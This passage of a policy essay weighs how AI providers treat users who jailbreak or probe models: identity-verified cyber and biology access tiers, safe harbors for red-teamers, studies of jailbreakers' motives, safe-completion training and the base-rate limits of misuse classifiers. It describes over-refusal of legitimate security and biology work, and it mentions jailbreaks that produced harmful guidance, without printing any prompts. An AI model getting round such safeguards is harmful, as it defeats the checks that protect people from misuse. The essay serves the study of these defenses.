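Waiting for a pattern also gives an attacker time to do damage. In one of the ShinyHunters attacks, the intruder went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Blocking individual answers can limit the damage while the provider gathers evidence, but a rule requiring weeks of observation before any suspension would be too slow for such cases. It would make more sense for the amount of history required to depend on the evidence, so that an attack in progress justifies immediate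 suspension but a string of failed jailbreaks does not.

The hardest problem is that careful attackers look ordinary. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users often resembled others in the type and number of techniques they used, and differed mainly in combining those techniques into a largely automated attack. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer of military goods whose requests for price quotes and tender documents each seemed mundane. It also notes that open malice often suggests an unsophisticated user, since a more capable one would hide it. Judging accounts by their behavior may therefore work best against people who are careless or already well into an attack.

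Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical, dual-use biology work, and that a classifier alone cannot allow the benefits while preventing the harm. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users, which would consider who the users are and where they work as well as what they ask.

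## The view that users should be sorted by verified identity

If a provider can't tell from the text why someone wants an answer, it can ask who they are. On this view, users would prove their identity or profession before getting help with sensitive work, and the provider would hold them responsible for how they used that help. Suppliers of dangerous chemicals do much the same when they sell to registered laboratories and record who bought what, rather than searching each order for signs of malice.

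A verified identity is some evidence of a user's purpose, since a bank's security team, for example, has an obvious reason to study malware (software written to spy or do damage). Verification also makes misuse riskier, because a ban tied to a passport is much harder to escape than one tied to an email address. The operator in Bangladesh could rotate through 29 accounts, but few people could do that if each account required a different passport.

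### OpenAI's program, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI admitted that earlier restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work" and presented the program as a way to reduce it. Ordinary users got a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, with classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Security professionals could apply for looser restrictions, and those who needed an even more permissive model could request an invitation. No user was allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization.

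To join OpenAI's trusted cyber access program, individuals go through a government ID check, identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and a check of signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An outside company, Persona, handles the verification.

By June the program had three levels, listed in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with "more precise safeguards" for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized model for authorized attacks such as penetration tests. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced the current tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

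OpenAI also tightened its sign-in rules, because a verified account is worth stealing. According to *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to sign in with passkeys (cryptographic credentials that replace passwords) or physical security keys from June 1. Biometric Update reported that from September 1, individual members needed a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to copy or obtain through a fake login page. OpenAI's help page gives existing members until October 1. People who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but lose their special access.

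The table shows what each tier unlocks now.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
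| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. So despite the name "trusted access," an independent researcher who has shown a passport and bought a security key faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has done neither.

Approved users must turn Daybreak on before it affects a request. OpenAI limits them to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to resell or share access. Its rules also prohibit dual-use work done "with malicious intent", so a verified user's purpose still matters.

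### Anthropic's programs

Anthropic was already vetting some users by hand in May 2025. It examined whether their organization was legitimate, whether they followed its policies and how well they protected information before giving them models without certain classifiers. By July 2026 it had a free program for security professionals, with a single level of access. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels.

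| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
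| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals need a paid plan, a description of their security work and a physical photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and recent evidence of client work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

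Approved users should be blocked less often, though Anthropic warns that some blocks will continue. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so nobody can use it), physical damage and any request with stated malicious intent.

The process can be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and had approval within three hours. The researcher suspected that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organization, such as published research or conference talks. That is one successful applicant's guess, but if it's right, a talented beginner will have more trouble getting approved than a professional with the same intentions.

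A refused applicant keeps ordinary access and can apply again after seven days. Anthropic can refuse an applicant it doesn't suspect, because it also considers whether it can confirm what an organization does, whether somebody could force the organization to hand over its access, and whether the organization mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of malice, and a provider shouldn't count it against the account later. OpenAI gives unsuccessful applicants less help, since its support staff aren't allowed to override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

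Biology has separate access programs, and approval for cybersecurity doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards. In August, Claude Fable 5 still passed dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research. Later that month, *Expanding support for scientists* offered laboratories a Claude plan but kept biologists and chemists on Opus models. Vetted life scientists can now get broader access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Claude Mythos 5.2.

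According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the widely available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the safeguards account for the difference between them. On a general test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. The safeguards evidently lower performance only slightly across science as a whole, but they may apply to a virologist's entire project.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions with service agreements. A biologist working alone can't join, although OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for beneficial research.

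The companies' program pages don't list the number of applicants, approvals or refusals. Anthropic has reported extending Project Glasswing, its earlier scheme for giving selected organizations access to Mythos models, to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries. Glasswing members are moving into Specialized Access. Without the number of refusals, outsiders can't tell how selective these programs are or whom they tend to reject.

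### How verification changes the screening problem

Verification splits users into two groups with different base rates of malicious intent. Suppose 10,000 people ask a provider for the riskier kinds of security help, and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious users but also flags 5% of the harmless ones would flag 90 malicious users and 495 harmless ones, so about 15% of the people it flags would be malicious.

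Now suppose 6,000 harmless users verify, and 10 malicious ones also get through the checks. The base rate among unverified users rises from 1% to about 2.3%. The same classifier flags 81 malicious and 195 harmless unverified users, so its precision roughly doubles to 29%, but about seven in ten flagged users are still harmless.

Many of the 3,900 harmless people without verification may be too young, have no suitable documents or have never heard of the program. The provider might wrongly treat their missing verification as a sign of guilt, reasoning that honest professionals can identify themselves and that anyone else who asks for an exploit must be hiding something. If it also makes its classifier stricter for unverified users, each of these harmless people becomes more likely to be falsely accused than before the program existed.

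Among verified users, the base rate in this example is below 0.2%, and the same classifier would flag about 300 harmless people to catch nine malicious ones. It therefore makes sense to interrupt verified users less often. However, the few attackers who passed verification would get more useful help than before. Both companies keep some safeguards after approval, and Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data by default so it can look for misuse.

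### Who is left out, and who gets in anyway

Teenagers are the clearest case of exclusion, because OpenAI rejects any applicant whose identity check shows they are under 18. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, and individuals need a paid plan and a hardware key. These requirements have little to do with whether a person means harm.

Supporters can reply that most people don't need special access. Anthropic lets everyone use its general models to review code, repair known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. This reply is good for ordinary programmers but less satisfactory for independent researchers, who can't apply for the higher tiers however skilled they are. Providers could help these researchers by letting a university or an established researcher vouch for them, or by approving a single project with a fixed end date.

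Verifying a user's identity also doesn't prove their intent. Bug bounty hunters can get Defense Access and can use their public profiles as evidence, so someone like the ShinyHunters attacker who claimed to have earned bounties might well pass with a valid passport. Supporters of verification usually reply that it still deters people who fear arrest and makes them easier to find afterwards. That seems right for many fraudsters, but a government can supply its hackers with genuine documents and a registered company.

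Someone who can't pass the checks may use the account of someone who has. Hardware keys protect well against stolen logins, but not against an approved user who rents out the account or turns to crime. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access automatically covers every user, so one application can extend to colleagues whose identity Anthropic hasn't checked. Red Team Access reduces this risk by requiring background checks and devices the organization controls.

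Access can also extend to partners' clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes approved partners bringing the company's cyber models into their own security products and services. In the managed services that Anthropic approves, the partner's staff must operate the model, and customers see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This limit is sensible because the program is meant to ensure that the provider knows who is using the model.

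The checks can also fail because of the provider's own mistakes. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after fixing a technical problem in its verification process. It apologized and told the affected users to apply again, without promising to approve them. A person who relied on this access for work could lose it without breaking any rule.

Finally, the programs collect sensitive information. A user may have to hand over an identity document and a picture of their face, while the provider keeps their questions about malware and attacks. Mythos models require 30 days of data retention by default. Anyone who stole both sets of records would know who was working on which weaknesses. Victims also can't replace their faces as they would a password. A provider could limit the damage by deleting the documents after the check and keeping only the result. Anthropic also plans to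 let eligible organizations store data in systems they control, but this won't help individual applicants.

Some honest people have good reasons to stay anonymous even if their data is perfectly secure. A researcher who wants to publish criticism of a provider may not want to give that provider their name first, especially when the provider can withdraw their access.

### The four accounts under this scheme

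The 15-year-old can't join OpenAI's program. This does little harm if the provider does no more than block the television jailbreak. But it would be unfair to treat the teenager as more suspicious for lacking a verification that the provider refuses to give.

The researcher can probably get Blue or Defense Access with a good description of the work, but verification changes what the model refuses, and the study measures what it refuses to tell ordinary users. On OpenAI's service, the researcher could leave Daybreak switched off and test the standard safeguards under a verified name. That might make hundreds of refusals look less suspicious, but it wouldn't authorize a jailbreak.

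A hobbyist who wants to run homemade programs on their own television meets one of OpenAI's conditions for approval, which is owning the device. Approval is still uncertain, because the project is not obviously defensive security work. Few people would buy a hardware key and send in a passport for a weekend project anyway. Most would stay unverified and either accept a refusal or try a jailbreak.

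The fraudster would probably stay on the general models too and keep asking polite questions. Those models would still answer some of the questions, because they also serve ordinary programmers. To get more advanced help, the fraudster would now have to use a convincing false identity, find an accomplice with an approved account, or register under their real name.

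## The view that most probing needs no penalty

Identity checks exclude the teenager, who is too young for them, and do little to help a hobbyist who won't send in a passport for a weekend project. On the most lenient of the four views, a provider doesn't need to know who these people are. It should block the harmful answer to the television jailbreak and leave all four accounts alone unless one does something worse than probing.

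Supporters argue that many people who test safeguards do useful work, and that penalties discourage this work. They also argue that a provider has little need to punish anyone for asking if it controls its system's answers well.

### Why people say they jailbreak models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, students, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

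The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. They recorded almost 27 hours of video, attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages, and grouped the labels into broader themes. By the end, new interviews were adding little. The peer-reviewed version appeared in PLOS ONE in January 2025.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as limit-seeking and non-malicious. The participants wanted to find out what they could get a model to do, and most did it for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another would start with an idle question about what the model might do and get "trapped for an hour or two". Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses in public. A few had professional reasons, including one who hoped for a job offer.

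Some participants played games with a set goal, such as getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, describe tax evasion or explain how to raise the dead. A person who wants to make methamphetamine would ask for the same recipe, so a provider that infers intent from the subject of a request will penalize some of the players.

The study is good evidence that harmless jailbreakers exist and come from many walks of life. It can't show what share of all jailbreakers they make up, and the researchers didn't design it to. They recruited people who posted their jailbreaks openly. A fraudster has good reasons not to post openly, and even stronger reasons not to join a recorded video call with academics. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Their definition of the activity also requires open sharing and the absence of malice, so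 it excludes a criminal who jailbreaks models in private.

The interviews are also old for this field. One participant argued that a rude answer hardly matters if only the user sees it. That was a reasonable view of a chatbot in early 2023, but it is less convincing for an agent that can take control of a television. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 22 more recent interviews, but only with people who build or reuse test data for AI models, so they can't replace the earlier ones.

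Harmless motives don't guarantee harmless results either. Inie and colleagues mention Robert Tappan Morris, who wrote a self-spreading program in 1988 "simply to see if it could be done" and brought down the early internet. A jailbroken answer is usually less dangerous than Morris's program because someone has to act on it, but the difference shrinks when the model can run commands itself.

### The case for safe harbors

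Some testers go further and report what they find, which lets companies repair flaws before criminals use them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' rules discourage this work. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarized images. Such suspensions came without refunds and quickly cost hundreds of dollars.

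Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers involved, so their paper can't show how common suspensions were. They also drew on informal discussions with colleagues, a sample they acknowledge leaves out anyone the rules had already scared away. The discussions suggested that there might also be less visible effects, such as researchers choosing a less sensitive subject to avoid trouble or sharing a serious flaw only with close contacts.

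The paper proposes two promises from companies. In a legal safe harbor, the company agrees not to sue good-faith researchers for breaking its terms or getting around its technical protections. In a technical safe harbor, it makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts and restores any it penalizes by mistake. Both would cover tests of anything the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. The safe harbors that existed at the time mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as ways into other people's accounts.

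The technical promise is probably more valuable to a researcher who sends hundreds of reworded requests, since a company can close an account much more easily than it can sue. It is also harder to keep, because the company has to recognize the researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access keys and take responsibility for any misuse of the keys. Alternatively, the company could run an open appeals process for people it has suspended. Advance approval keeps out impostors better, but an unaffiliated researcher would first have to find a sponsor.

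Several of the same researchers developed the idea in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. As Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI explains in *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), they recommend a standard form for reporting flaws, safe harbors for people who follow good-faith rules, and a center to coordinate reports across the industry. The center would be useful because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

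### What companies and prosecutors have adopted

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear what this covered.

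HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organizations, introduced a safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else makes a legal claim. These promises mainly concern the law, so if a classifier closes a researcher's account, the researcher might still have to argue that the exemption from the terms applies.

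Providers also have their own reporting programs, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Both companies pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and keep quiet about the findings unless the company consents. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed.

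Anthropic's newer jailbreak program, set up after the dispute over Fable 5, is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same flaw. But the program pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work with people who look for jailbreaks, so they see these programs from the tester's side. But it is hard to defend a system in which someone who reports such a finding can't get an answer.

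There has also been some progress towards the coordination center. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a tool that can send one report to everyone who needs to see it (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive its reports.

A company's promise not to sue doesn't prevent a criminal prosecution. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to a law firm's note on the legal site Mondaq, the policy doesn't affect civil claims, so a company can still sue. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, also told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry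 framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). It protects people who look for security flaws, and a chatbot's bad advice about drugs may not count as one.

### What separates good faith from abuse

Under the Justice Department's definition, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must take care to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to improve safety. The proposals and company policies add more specific duties. A provider can check some of these much more easily than others.

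| Condition | Can the provider check it? |
|---|---|
| Test only the systems that the rules cover | Yes, if the test stays on the provider's own service |
| Do no more than is necessary to prove the flaw | Partly, from the number and detail of the harmful answers |
| Don't harm people, disrupt systems or use other people's data | Only on its own service |
| Report the flaw promptly | Yes |
| Keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days | Only if somebody publishes them |
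| Don't demand money in return for silence | Yes, if the demand comes to the provider |

Quick reporting is probably the most useful of these conditions. A fraudster who depends on a jailbreak risks losing it by reporting it, whereas a researcher usually wants the company to know. But a fraudster with several jailbreaks could report one and keep the rest.

Some of the other conditions don't fit AI research very well. Anthropic's policy on reporting vulnerabilities, as CyberScoop describes it, allows only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. That limit makes sense for someone who has found a way into a database, but the researcher with hundreds of requests is measuring how often the model refuses, which one example can't show.

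A bigger problem for the lenient view is that a safe harbor covers testing done "solely" to make a system safer. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were jailbreaking for fun, as was the teenager, and most teenagers won't write a report afterwards. A safe harbor therefore protects the researcher but leaves out many of the harmless people the view is meant to protect.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues considered the most important thing to change. Under HackerOne's standard, the organization and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, turn to common practice. The organization also can't withdraw the protection later because of a disagreement. These rules are fairer to researchers, but they provide no one to settle disputes that common practice doesn't resolve.

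### When an attacker claims to be a researcher

A fraudster can claim to be doing safety research as easily as security testing. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under a safe harbor depends on what a person did, which someone can examine afterwards. A person who used a jailbreak to rob people would lose the protection, so the law would deter them as much as before.

This is a good answer about lawsuits, which were probably never a fraudster's main worry. It is a weaker answer about accounts, because an examination takes time, and an attack like the three-hour ShinyHunters intrusion could be over before the examination is finished.

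A stronger reply is that a safe harbor doesn't require the provider to give anyone a harmful answer. The provider can keep blocking the researcher's requests, which is often what the researcher wants to measure. It can also suspend an account during an attack on a named company and consider the claim of good faith later. If the claim is true, the researcher loses a few days. The provider does give up the ability to ban someone permanently for the jailbreak alone.

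Evidence from before the suspension should count for more than an explanation given after it. A dated research plan, an earlier report to the company or a university's approval would be hard to invent afterwards. However, a past record as a researcher is not enough, given that the ShinyHunters attacker claimed to have earned bug bounties. HackerOne's standard would not protect that attacker, because it excludes research done for extortion.

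### Controlling the answer instead of judging the person

The teenager and the hobbyist need a different defense, because neither is really a researcher. Supporters of the lenient view can say that who is asking doesn't matter as long as the answer is safe.

OpenAI has trained its models partly on this principle. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains that the company used to train models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent the prompt suggested. The results could be arbitrary. An older model, o3, gave full technical details when asked one question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

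The newer method, safe-completion training, bases the model's reward on its answer. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general information, and declining while suggesting something safer. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the two multiplied together. Suppose dangerous instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the explanation.

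Intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should withhold even general information that it would give other users. OpenAI also labeled its test prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious to see how the method worked on each type.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5, which had the new training, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and made little difference on the others. On malicious prompts, the safe answers from the model with the new training were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings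 and safer alternatives where the other model refused.

People who didn't know which model was which reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the new method's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new method more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new models' mistakes also tended to be less serious. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

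These results are encouraging for the lenient view because the biggest safety gain in the controlled comparison was on dual-use requests, where intent is hardest to judge. But the human ratings imply that about one in ten answers was unsafe, and all the prompts concerned illegal behavior. OpenAI's researchers also graded each answer separately, so the results don't measure how much information a user could collect by asking repeatedly.

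### How users react to a limited answer

Ordinary users also seem to dislike partial answers much less than refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate a total of 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant received a question and an invented reason for asking it. In one example, the participant wanted classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to turn them into something offensive. The chatbot answered fully, refused, refused with an explanation, suggested another subject, or gave a vague answer with no usable detail.

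The participants liked full answers best, even when their invented reason for asking was malicious. Of the four ways to withhold an answer, being vague lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction the least, by less than half as much as a flat refusal. The reason for asking had almost no effect on ratings by itself. The participants were all in the United States, and they were playing a part, so a real fraudster might react differently.

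The vague answers in this study didn't tell users that the chatbot was holding something back. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets a vague reply might think the model doesn't know. In OpenAI's fireworks example, GPT-5 openly declined to give the details and then offered safer help. This seems better, even if some users would find it more annoying, because an honest user then knows to look elsewhere or explain what they need.

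Explaining a harmless purpose does help. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 questions that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and explains, after a refusal, that they are taking a marketing course. An AI model played the user in 5,970 conversations. For each question, the researchers had a list of about 18 pieces of harmless information that would meet the user's real need, and they counted how many the tested model supplied.

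| Model | Need met by first answer | Need met after the user explained | Conversations with a harmful first answer | Conversations with any harmful answer after the user explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

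Every model became more useful after the user explained their purpose, and all but one ended up supplying more than when the user gave the purpose at the start. When the user only complained about the refusal, the next answer was less useful than average and no safer. A chance to explain could help people like Helton, whose innocent question about git triggered a warning. An account penalty after the first refusal would have ended these conversations before the user could clear up the misunderstanding.

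The last two columns are worrying, though. Harmfulness increased partly because longer conversations give a model more chances to produce a harmful answer. It also rose when the user explained nothing, but by less. Conversations that began with a flat refusal still ended up about as harmful as the others.

All the simulated users were harmless, but a fraudster could type the same sentence about a marketing course, and the models have no way to check it. The large differences between models suggest that a provider can let users explain themselves without giving up much safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 came fairly close to doing this, but it also supplied less of what users needed than most of the other models.

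### Passing the request to an older model

Another way to limit an answer is to have a less capable model write it. Fable 5 did this by passing biology questions to Opus 5, and Anthropic does something similar for cybersecurity. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to one of the Fable models or Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the software reruns the request on the older Opus 4.8. The session then stays on that model until the user switches back. Anthropic's documentation tells users that this is "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag".

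The classifier makes mistakes, and users have complained about being switched to Opus 4.8 while working on a driver for their own 3D printer or taking apart an old game. But a mistaken switch does them little harm, since Opus 4.8 can still do much of the work. The hobbyist could carry on with the television project, perhaps more slowly.

OpenAI's classifiers have also had trouble with this kind of harmless project in Codex, but the result was harsher because the mistake shut out the user instead of changing the model. Cornelißen, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, describes a developer who lost access after working on Samsung televisions. The developer said they had done "only local reverse engineering", meaning they took apart software on their own equipment. An OpenAI employee replied publicly that such blocks were "mostly accidental" and that the company did not prohibit reverse engineering.

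Passing requests to an older model works only while that model is safe enough. Opus 4.8 will presumably give the fraudster some help too. As older models become more capable, providers will have to add more safeguards to them or find weaker ones.

### The attacker who keeps trying

If failed attempts have no consequences, a patient attacker can make as many as they like. Suppose a safeguard stops a harmful request 99 times out of 100. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the safeguard fails only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker will do better by learning from each refusal.

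The lenient view therefore depends heavily on how good the safeguards are. Fable 5 held up well in Anthropic's own testing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that somebody found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of such jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A provider whose safeguards fail this often can't rely on them alone.

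Supporters can reply that unpenalized attempts also help the provider. Each attempt shows its staff a technique, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If the provider bans an attacker, they may open a new account, and the provider then loses track of which attempts came from the same person. This argument is fair, but it assumes that the provider notices the successful attempt, and a jailbreak that works well may look like an ordinary conversation.

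The provider could also slow the user down after repeated failures. This would slightly inconvenience the teenager, who will probably lose interest, but seriously hinder someone who needs thousands of attempts. It would also delay the researcher, who could submit a research plan to get a higher limit. But such a limit is already account-level enforcement, so supporters who accept it are in effect arguing for the mildest penalty that works.

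An attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions is harder to stop, because a safeguard that judges answers one at a time has nothing to block. The provider would need a record of what each account has obtained, as in Isak and Dressman's method. But it could leave the account open and use the record only to restrict later answers on the same subject. A wrongly flagged web developer would then lose some help with one project, and could explain what the website was for.

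The number of unpenalized attempts a provider can tolerate also depends on what one success would reveal. If the television jailbreak works on the hundredth try, the attacker learns how to take over some televisions, and the manufacturer can repair the flaw. Unpenalized attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon are much harder to justify, because nobody can take back a complete answer.

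## Can a few attackers be found among many users? Lessons from insider-threat programs

People who would leave most probing unpunished usually make an exception for the most dangerous requests, so a provider needs a way to find the few users who mean harm. Employers have looked for spies, saboteurs and thieves among their staff for decades. Their experience suggests that the result of even a fairly accurate test can be a bad reason to punish someone.

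### Why a good classifier flags mostly harmless people

In an example with invented numbers, 2 million people probe an AI system in a year and 2,000 of them are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%. A classifier catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 19,980 | 21,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 1,978,020 | 1,978,220 |
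| Total | 2,000 | 1,998,000 | 2,000,000 |

The classifier classifies 99% of users correctly, but only about 8% of the users it flags are malicious. This is because there are 999 harmless users for every malicious one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them means about ten false alarms per malicious user.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result more quickly when written with odds:

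odds of malice after the flag = odds of malice before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the classifier flags malicious users divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones, here 90% / 1% = 90. Before a flag, the odds that a user is malicious are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, giving 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. To reach even odds, the provider would need evidence 999 times as common among malicious users as among harmless ones.

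The result also depends on the base rate, which nobody knows because providers learn about malicious users mainly by catching them. If only 200 of the 2 million users were malicious, the same classifier's precision would be below 1%, and if 20,000 were, it would be about 48%. Benchmark results such as the F1 scores that Ferrao and colleagues reported don't establish how precise a classifier would be on ordinary traffic, because they depend partly on the share of harmful prompts in each test set, which is usually far higher than in ordinary traffic.

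### What a second check adds

The obvious remedy is to check the flagged users again. If a second classifier is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will again flag 1,620 of the 1,800 malicious users but only about 200 of the 19,980 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 89%, but the provider now misses 380 malicious users instead of 200.

Independence is hard to achieve, however, because it requires that harmless users flagged by the first check be no more likely than other harmless users to be flagged by the second. Many of the 19,980 harmless users flagged by the first check will be penetration testers, crime novelists or students on a security course, and a second model given the same conversations will find the same exploit code and talk of poisons. If it wrongly flags half of the 19,980, 9,990 harmless people remain alongside the 1,620 malicious ones, and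 precision is only about 14%.

Human review can have the same weakness. Reviewers who see the classifier's label before reading the conversation may look for reasons to agree with it, and those who see only the text have no better information about the user's purpose than the classifier had. Repeated flags can also mislead, because if a classifier mistakes the hobbyist's television project for an attack on forty evenings, the forty flags together are not much stronger evidence than the first.

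A second check helps most when it adds new information, such as a complaint from a victim, a bank's report that a payment card was stolen, or proof that the user owns the device they are working on. Behavior across an account can also help if the provider looks for actions that harmless people in the same line of work rarely take.

### How sure a provider needs to be

Whether 8% or 89% is enough depends on what the provider intends to do. Let p be the probability that a user is malicious, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_fn the cost of a false negative. If the provider acts, it risks penalizing a harmless user, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp. If it doesn't, it risks leaving a malicious user alone, at an expected cost of p × C_fn. Acting has the lower expected cost when

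p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

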